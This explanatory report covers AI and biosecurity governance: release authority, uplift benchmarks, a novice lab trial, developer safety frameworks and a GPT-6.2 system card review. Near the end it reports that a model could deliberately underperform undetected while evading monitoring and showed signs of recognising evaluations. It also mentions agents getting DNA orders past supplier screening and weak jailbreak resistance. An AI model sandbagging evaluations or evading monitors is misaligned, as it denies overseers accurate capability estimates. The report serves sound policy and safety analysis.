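# AI and Pathogens: Who Sets the Rules, and Who Reviews Models and Their Outputs

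## What is there to review, and why is biology treated differently?

Biosecurity is the work of preventing people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing toxins and pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease). For decades it dealt mainly with laboratories, freezers and shipments. It now also has to deal with artificial intelligence, because chatbots can explain virology papers and help plan experiments, and some specialised models can write new genetic sequences. Much of this is good for medicine. Protein language models, for example, learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used these models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which variants of the virus would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines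 and treatments. The predictions about variants would also be useful to anyone who wanted a virus to escape immunity.

That is why some people have called for approval of what AI models output about pathogens. In practice, this approval covers five decisions, which different people make at different times, from when a developer gathers training data to when somebody orders materials for an experiment.

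### Five decisions

1. Which data may a model learn from? Developers choose for themselves, and most of the big databases of genetic sequences and protein structures are open to anyone. Some collections are more guarded: at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a committee has to approve requests for the more sensitive human genetic data.
2. May the developer release the model at all? The developer itself decides, normally under a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the protections that each level of ability requires.
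3. Who may use which capabilities? This too is the developer's choice. It can offer the public one version and give a fuller one to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked.
4. Does the user see a particular answer? Software settles this within seconds, following rules that the developer wrote.
5. May somebody make the design in a laboratory? Here the say belongs to other people: the researcher's own institution, whoever funds the work, the government in the case of certain listed agents, and the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

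No public body approves individual answers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report on US biosecurity by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, surveys American and European rules, which include duties to publish policies, run tests and report incidents. None of these rules requires an official to review a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. People ask so many questions that an agency probably could not review each answer, so a regulator that wanted to influence answers would have to regulate the filters.

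Developers therefore have almost complete control over the first four decisions. California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but they set their own capability thresholds (the levels of ability that trigger stronger protections or a halt). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the companies' biosecurity commitments as voluntary, self-assessed and open to revision without outside oversight. The people who make the fifth decision will often know nothing about the model or conversation that produced a design.

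### Two kinds of model, and the words for controlling them

General-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini handle many kinds of task, including biology. Biological AI tools perform narrower tasks with biological data. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, predicts the effects of mutations and generates new DNA sequences.

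For a reviewer, the important difference between chatbots and biological tools is the input. A chatbot receives a request in words, so it can infer the user's intent and decline. Chan and colleagues point out that a model that takes in a sequence and returns a sequence has no information about intent, and so no basis for declining. The makers of such tools are also widely scattered. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The distinction between chatbots and biological tools is becoming less clear, though. Some protein-design tools now take instructions in plain English, and a general-purpose model working as an agent can operate a biological tool on the user's behalf.

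*Dual-use* describes knowledge or tools that can be used for both legitimate work and harm. For example, a map of the mutations that let influenza evade antibodies helps the people who update the flu vaccine, but it would also help someone trying to defeat the vaccine.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other resources alone, such as internet search. Suppose two groups of students work through the same genetics problems, one with a search engine and the other with a search engine and a chatbot. The difference between their scores is the uplift. The comparison with search matters because a model that recites a textbook may sound alarming but add very little. Studies so far have found more uplift on computer-based tasks than in hands-on laboratory work.

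Two mechanisms can keep an answer from a user. In a *refusal*, the model itself declines a request, as it learned to do in training. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write a prescription in a real doctor's name. A *classifier* is a separate program that scans prompts and answers and blocks or flags those it identifies as hazardous. An e-mail spam filter is a familiar example. A company can replace a classifier without retraining the model, so classifiers are easier than refusals to tighten or loosen after release.

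Both mechanisms mostly look at content, but the risk also depends on intent. As an FBI agent, Edward You worked on the first US guidance for sellers of synthetic DNA. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the group working on it had to ask what people were ordering and with what intent. The group had more expertise on the first question and did much less with the second. AI developers are in a similar position, because a vaccine researcher and someone dangerous may ask about a virus in identical words.

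Under *managed access*, a developer tries to address the question of intent by giving a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Developers can change the terms under pressure, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3. The company first offered the model only through a web server for non-commercial research, so users could send queries but not run the model themselves. After researchers objected, it released the code and made the model's parameters available on request to eligible non-commercial researchers.

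*Open weights* are at the other end of the scale. The developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify them. A plant-breeding laboratory could adapt such a model to its own crop without asking permission. Many scientists favour open release because of this freedom, but it also ends the developer's control. Chan and colleagues call access the most consequential layer of protection because monitoring, output screening and the withdrawal of a user's account all work only if the developer still runs the system. The second decision can therefore undo the third and fourth, and it can also weaken the first. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and another team later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. The recovered ability was modest, but this shows that leaving data out is weak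 protection once other people hold the weights.

### What sets pathogens apart

Most kinds of dangerous knowledge are not subject to special controls. The case for them is stronger in biology than in most subjects, first because pathogens copy themselves. A contagious agent can keep spreading after a single release, whereas a bomb does its damage once. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that one successful attack could kill millions of people. When the worst case is that large, even a small probability justifies precautions that would look excessive elsewhere.

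Protective and harmful work also overlap in biology. Nuclear policy, the usual comparison, could rely on a rough separation of the two. International inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civil use, weapons programmes need enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either is expensive and leaves traces that other countries can detect. US law also classifies information about nuclear weapons as soon as it is created. Biology has no equivalent of the enrichment plant, because the reagents and machines are on general sale, the agents often occur in nature, and the techniques that could produce a weapon also produce vaccines. A blanket ban on using AI in virology would take a useful tool from the people who defend against outbreaks.

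This is why most serious proposals cover only a small part of the field. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University says governance should, at a minimum, address AI that makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new agents capable of starting a pandemic among people, animals or plants. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a similar proposal from researchers to leave most biological data open and protect only a narrow band. Narrow rules hinder science less, but it is harder to decide exactly what they should cover.

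The third reason is the gap between having information and causing harm. A person with complete and correct instructions still needs materials, equipment and skill, including tacit skill learned by doing experiments and watching them fail. Chan and colleagues distinguish several achievements that public discussion tends to conflate: predicting what a protein does, improving an existing sequence, designing a new protein, writing a whole genome, building something that lives, and building something dangerous to people. Researchers have used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Nobody has published an experimentally confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen.

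These physical steps help the defender because each is another place to stop someone, though it is less certain how long they will remain effective. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes the physical bottlenecks as still important but weakening, and lists insiders, unscreened DNA suppliers and open models among the causes. The steps also make a single answer about a pathogen hard to judge, because it is at most one contribution to a long project and the reviewer, human or software, has to guess the rest.

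### The contrast with cyber misuse

AI developers also test their models for help with hacking, where information can lead to harm with almost no further steps. A model with network access and suitable tools can search for a weakness in a computer system, write a program that exploits it and run the program without human help. In biology, a model usually produces only text or a sequence, which someone then has to use in a laboratory.

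Automation is reducing that contrast. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which a liquid-handling robot, directed by scripts from an OpenAI model, assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Commercial "cloud laboratories" already run experiments that clients design remotely. But a robot needs a stocked laboratory, whose owner can refuse the job, whereas an attack over the internet may not involve anyone who can refuse.

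Sherwood-Randall and colleagues add two differences between biological and cyber risk. The first is the attackers' motive. Ransomware and theft support a large criminal trade that keeps improving its methods, but no comparable business exists for biological weapons. The attackers to worry about are therefore the much smaller number with ideological or geopolitical motives, or a wish for mass destruction, which makes an attack less likely on any given day. The second difference is who pays for defence. Companies buy protection against hackers because they are themselves the victims, whereas the harm from a released pathogen would fall on the public and on governments, so an AI or biotechnology company has a weaker commercial reason to prevent it. Of all the contrasts with cyber risk, this one seems the best argument for public rules in biology, because it gives a reason to expect voluntary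 effort to fall short even where everyone involved means well.

Cyber defenders also learn from frequent real attacks. Deliberate biological attacks are rare, so anyone who sets a threshold for biological capability has to rely on experiments and expert judgement, with little record of actual misuse to check them against.

### Setting standards, testing and stopping a release

Discussions of who "oversees" AI and biology often confuse three jobs. The first is writing the standard, which sets out what a developer should test for and what counts as a worrying result. The second is testing a particular model against that standard. The third is stopping a release if the result is bad. A body can have the authority to do one of these without the others, so a report that a government centre tested a model doesn't mean the centre could have blocked its release.

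In the United States, for example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary standards for AI safety. Its testing centre, CAISI (CAISSI in reports from October 2026), can assess advanced models for national-security risks, but only if the developer agrees. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no federal law that clearly empowers an agency to impose binding safety standards on AI models. General powers such as export controls may give the government some leverage, but Congress did not design them for reviewing models. The company that built a model and wants to sell it therefore ordinarily decides whether to release it.

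*External review* is any assessment by a body other than the developer. It is advisory unless that body can stop the release. *Approval* is permission required before the release can go ahead.

Other parts of biosecurity divide the jobs differently. A federal policy of July 2026 covers gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more harmful or more contagious. Proposals will get external review from a government board, which will make a recommendation to the funding agency, and the agency can refuse them, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. For synthetic DNA, under a policy of November 2026, NIST will both write the screening standards and test the screening software, and the penalty for breaking the rules is the loss of federal research money. *New U.S. DNA screening policy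 covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, points out that this penalty doesn't affect privately funded laboratories, because they have no federal grants to lose.

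## How much do AI models help someone misuse pathogens?

Someone has to decide which kinds of help are worrying before measuring how much of it AI provides. For example, a chatbot that explains how salmonella spreads in a kitchen gives its user information about a pathogen, but that is no reason for a regulator to delay the model's release.

### Which capabilities matter most

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should start with anything that could lead to a pandemic in people or a comparable event in animals or plants. Toxins, which don't spread from person to person, would come later. They add that nobody could test a model for every biological accident or crime it might contribute to. In the later journal version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological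 AI models*, they acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice gives more attention to smaller, more common hazards.

Many biosecurity rules work from lists of named pathogens, which are little use against an agent that nobody has made yet. Pannu and colleagues would keep the lists for controlling access to physical organisms, but they want AI tests to look for *capabilities of concern*, meaning things a model can do that would make an agent more dangerous, whichever agent it is. Their categories come from US policy on dual-use research and include making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects, helping it resist medicines and recreating an extinct virus. Of the AI abilities they gave as illustrations, scientists had fully demonstrated only one, generating virus variants that evade immunity.

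The 2024 version also rejects a popular test question, whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning". The question is ambiguous, fits specialised biological tools badly, and leaves out accidents by people who meant no harm. Starting with pandemics seems right, but deciding how much help with one of these capabilities is too much still requires measurement.

### What models can do on their own

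The cheapest way to measure this is with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses expert-written questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. That result dates from early 2025, and o3 is now an old model.

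Newer benchmarks test practical tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three: writing code for a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. In the same project, a robot assembled DNA from a model's scripts, so at least some of the output worked outside the computer. However, the tasks require software skills as well as biology, so the comparison disadvantages virologists who rarely write code.

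SecureBio, a non-profit that builds tests of this kind, combines several benchmarks into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the index rises clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family, but only because their developers added safeguards that make them refuse risky questions. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks the ability or that it refuses to answer, and testers need access to a version without the safeguards to measure the underlying ability. SecureBio measures refusals directly with a separate benchmark, BioTIER.

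A single index is useful for showing a trend but less useful for setting a limit, because nobody knows how many more people could do something dangerous when the score rises by ten points. SecureBio itself expects dangerous ability in biology to emerge along a spectrum, with no clear threshold.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models. The study used item response theory, a method exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together. The remaining tasks still distinguish between models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult ones that researchers believe are relevant to real risk. This is a reason to take the gains seriously, although the link between those tasks and real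 risk is still a theory.

### Novices with a model and a computer

A benchmark score describes the model alone. To measure uplift, researchers have to give a model to some people and withhold it from others.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on biology work that needs only a computer. One group could search the internet, and another had access to several leading models. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, describes ten tasks on subjects such as virology troubleshooting, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. The group with models was 4.16 times as accurate as the other group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so the uplift is large even at the low end.

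The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The participants were new to biology, but some in both groups had experience prompting or evaluating AI models, so someone new to both biology and AI might have benefited less from the models.

### The laboratory trial

Studies of hands-on work are rare, and most have been short or had at most ten participants. The main exception is a randomised trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

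A randomized trial included 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The control group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

The trial had five tasks: pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were its core because together they model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. A harmless virus used in gene therapy stood in for a dangerous one. Participants got safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols or instruction. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The people who assessed the samples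 didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few people did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

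Other measures look better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked across the four later tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result was in, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered comparison. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the pattern a positive trend, which seems about right.

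Most experts had expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict, before the results came out, how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
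|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though virologists know the work best. The groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about setting a threshold by asking specialists how hard something is for a beginner.

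### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from estimating real-world risk. The results above give several reasons for this gap.

One explanation is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice looking at a dish of cells may not know that anything has gone wrong, let alone which details to mention. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices struggle to recognise a wrong answer, which a trained biologist might catch. In the cell-growing task, the people who used the models most did no better than the rest, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The computer-based study is consistent with this explanation, because people who can't use a model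 well will do worse than the model alone.

Another reason is that a benchmark score rises with each correct answer, but a laboratory procedure fails if any essential step fails. Someone with an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten essential steps right has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of finishing the procedure. A big improvement on a few steps may therefore hardly affect how many people finish.

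Tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, may be another obstacle. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. A later look at the records makes it less certain that hands-on skill was the main obstacle, though many people took the trial as proof that it was.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks. They focused on a step in the DNA task that requires no manual skill, choosing which pieces to join. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people began their final attempt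 with the right pieces and method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

That figure probably overstates a typical novice's skill at lab work, since people who choose correctly are likely to be more careful in general. Even so, wrong choices on paper account for a good part of the failures, and the models frequently gave wrong advice. The cell-growing task fits this account too. Experts had expected it to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it in eight weeks without a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals shouldn't rely on inexperience to protect the public.

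Developers can correct a model's bad advice much faster than a novice can learn good technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered people, and that they handle badly written prompts better. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Neither finding shows that a novice would succeed. The biggest gap in the evidence now is that nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models.

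### The sceptical case of 2024, and what has changed

Doubts that AI models help people misuse pathogens were easier to defend two years ago. The early evidence on chatbots came largely from two small studies, published in late 2023 and early 2024, in which people playing attackers drew up plans. Pannu and colleagues note that neither study found a statistically significant advantage over a search engine, but they warn against treating such small studies as a guide to later models.

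Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made the fullest case for doubt in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025, first released in December 2024). They considered much of the research speculative or weak in method, and judged that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They wanted researchers to spell out how a model would lead to physical harm, then test that path under realistic conditions with proper controls. They opposed requiring companies to run assessments that lacked this rigour, and recommended that policy target specialised tools and particular stages on the path to harm rather than all general-purpose models.

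The complaint about method was fair, and the Active Site trial answers it well. Its main result is consistent with the sceptics' view. But they wrote before anyone had found a fourfold uplift on computer-based tasks, and before agents were beating experts at practical jobs. The advice to concentrate on specialised tools also looks weaker now. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how general-purpose models can increasingly run some biological design work by themselves. This gives more people access to specialised tools and lets experts test far more designs. Rules that cover only specialised tools will miss part of the risk if chatbots can operate those tools.

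### Has AI crossed a dangerous threshold?

The dispute reached the general public in autumn 2026. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a warning about AI in the wrong hands from Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder and a major funder of global health. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gates also told interviewer Ezra Klein that AI had crossed danger thresholds in both biology and cybersecurity early in the year, and that leaving the industry to regulate itself was "insane".

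Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on preventing AI-enabled attacks, had given a calmer assessment a month earlier. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Guerra told Owens (2026) that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast, but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". RAND still calls for nine kinds of protection, including controls on the most sensitive biological data. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), from MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, notes that quite a few scientists are less worried and think existing measures are enough.

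Gates and Guerra contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. The word "most" allows that AI has crossed some thresholds, and the two may have different thresholds in mind. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, explains that the threshold that worries Gates most is whether AI can *design* a weapon capable of killing millions. Panjabi accepts that AI has crossed a line but thinks the next threshold, whether AI can help carry out a design in the physical world, matters more. In Panjabi's view, AI hasn't removed the practical barriers to doing that.

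The published evidence fits Guerra's position better. AI helps a lot with computer-based work, including some that used to need an expert. But there is still no confirmed AI-designed human pathogen, and the one large trial of laboratory work found no clear benefit from AI. Gates could still be right, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and evidence suggests that newer ones help more. Disagreement about the size of the risk is mostly about how long the physical steps will remain an obstacle.

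### What a rule-maker can and cannot infer

A rule-maker can safely assume, without waiting for more benchmarks, that current models make beginners much better at the parts of biology done on a computer. It is also reasonable to assume that a mid-2025 model gave the average novice at most a modest advantage in laboratory work. Based on their pooled estimate, Hong and colleagues think an effect above about 2.6 times is unlikely for a typical task.

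Their trial does not show that the models are safe, and they warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and participants practised the stages separately instead of carrying a single project from start to finish. It was harder in other ways, because participants worked alone, had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions. It also included no trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes and already have the manual skills, so the effect on them could be quite different.

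None of this gives the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether somebody stops them. Anthropic has disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, but such disclosures don't show what the users could have achieved in a laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell only slightly, to 0.2%, after the forecasters learned the trial's results. These estimates are informed guesses, and the individual answers varied enormously.

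If there is no clear line, a government can still decide in advance what it will react to. Pannu and colleagues want every test tied to a threshold and a response before the results come in, with regular updates as models improve. Panjabi proposes three triggers, each with its own response:

- If someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement, independent evaluators should test models before release.
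- If somebody orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory, biological design tools should carry watermarks and tracing.
- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, governments should expand screening at DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories, and for machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench.

The response to the first trigger seems worth having in place before the trigger occurs, since without independent testing a government may not find out that it has occurred. Researchers could check the third trigger now by repeating the 2025 trial with current models. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group finished the core tasks, against 5% of the control group. Under that scenario, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose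 from 0.3% to 0.7%. For an actual repeat in 2026, they expected a success rate of only about 7% with AI.

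## How do developers decide whether a model is safe to release?

Pannu and colleagues wanted every test tied to a threshold and a response before anyone saw the results. The largest American developers try to do this with their safety frameworks. Staff typically test a version of the model without safeguards and compare the results with the framework's thresholds. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer adds protections, and senior people then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

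A company can therefore sell a model that is over a capability threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is over the company's first biological threshold, but OpenAI made it available to the public on 17 November 2026 because it judged the protections around the model good enough.

### Where the companies draw their lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, has two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, also has two thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version of September 2025, has one, which also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. In shortened form, they are:

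| Developer | Help for people with few skills or resources | Help towards new or worse weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond past catastrophes (February 2026 wording, revised in May) |
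| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

All of these describe who would benefit and how much damage they could do. Each depends on a word such as "meaningful" or "severe" that the company has to interpret, rather than on a test score. A company might count the gain that Zhang found among novices on computer-based tasks as meaningful help, but not the smaller gain that Active Site estimated for laboratory work.

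OpenAI judges how much a model would help with an attack by comparing it with the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If it compared each model only with the previous one, a series of models could make an attack much easier while each appeared to add little.

A high benchmark score doesn't settle whether a model is safe to release, either. BGR reported that OpenAI rated o3 below High despite its strong results on the Virology Capabilities Test. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach that level.

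The companies combine benchmarks with expert judgement to decide which risk level a model has reached. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety report for a model aimed at life scientists, includes tests of laboratory protocols, virology troubleshooting, knowledge relevant to biological risk, and the behaviour of proteins and viruses. Anthropic has also run small trials in which people playing attackers write plans with and without a model. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below the real threshold, so that its staff look more closely at a model before it reaches the real one.

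The protections are similar too. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At Critical, it must meet the same condition during development, even if it plans no release. Anthropic's minimum protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), are classifiers, access controls and security controls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has committed to keep at least these protections for models that reach its biological and chemical thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Google DeepMind asks its staff for a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low.

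### Who signs off

At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews both and assesses the remaining risk. When OpenAI introduced the two reports, it explained that the group then advises top leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject this advice. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

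Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to release a model. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic but can choose most of its directors. In principle, the trust could replace a board it thought reckless, though probably not fast enough to stop a particular release. The current policy also has rules for choosing outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports and for giving those experts access.

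At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body has to find the safety case adequate before general release. Its framework gives much less detail than OpenAI's about who could overrule that body. At all three companies, only company executives or directors can veto a release.

### Meta, xAI and a Chinese framework

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) bases release decisions on how much a model would contribute to catastrophic scenarios. If a model would "uniquely enable" one, Meta stops development. If it would significantly help someone carry one out but not uniquely enable it, Meta keeps the model in-house until it has reduced the risk. The "uniquely enable" standard is hard to meet because a rival's model can often give similar help.

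xAI, the maker of Grok, attaches a number to its safeguards. Under its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted biological and chemical queries in xAI's tests. The rule is admirably clear, and an outsider with the same questions could check it. But it takes no account of how good the answers are. A 5% failure rate is also less reassuring than it sounds if people can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one answer.

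In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which develops the Intern models, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that a developer should not accept. It is a proposal for developers generally, so it doesn't bind commercial companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

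### GPT-6.2, from test to decision

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its biology section has one set of tests for High, another for Critical, and some assessments for information only.

There was little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol would meet OpenAI's High threshold, since the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, already had. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of a regular series of system card reviews, reports that scores on the High tests fell slightly. OpenAI still determined that both models meet the threshold.

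Judging whether the model had reached the Critical level was harder. Scores on those tests rose slightly overall, and OpenAI also tried several new ways to look for abilities that might matter at that level. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of these methods.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict how experiments will turn out. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they hadn't shared publicly, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. For each one, the model received the background and a hypothesis, and estimated the probability that the experiment would support it. A model that predicts results well could help any research team, including one with bad intentions, avoid many failed experiments. With only 21 results, a few lucky guesses would noticeably change the score.

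In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods for making predictions in computational biology, such as how stable a protein is. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. It tests for scientific creativity because that might lead to dangerous research that nobody has thought to test for.

Sequitur Research's test comes closest to the part of the Critical definition in which a model does all the work itself. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results. It had to operate the instruments, recover from its own mistakes and interpret the data, all without guidance once the run had started. The task would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers would have. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet have even an indicative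 threshold for a worrying result, so no score on this test could have required the company to act.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to ask a version of Astra without safeguards for ideas for biological threats. They kept their prompts short and open-ended, to imitate a non-specialist at an early stage. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This is good news, but it is limited evidence about Critical, which concerns what a model could do for an expert. An expert would ask better questions and persist longer. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could be dangerous. That seems reasonable, but it means other scientists can't check the verdict.

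OpenAI rated both models High. The evidence fits that level better than Critical. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step change in biology, although it found a weakness in refusals that OpenAI fixed before release. Mowshowitz also doubts that the models belong at Critical, but isn't confident of this.

Part of that uncertainty is whether models show their full ability in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. No published evidence shows that either model deliberately underperformed in a biology test. But if one had, its scores would look much like those of a less capable model, and the experts' exercise would have the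 same problem.

After settling on High, OpenAI still had to judge the safeguards. Its tests had found that the new models were worse than earlier ones at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, but Mowshowitz thinks this solved only part of the problem. OpenAI then released both models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

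### Acting without proof

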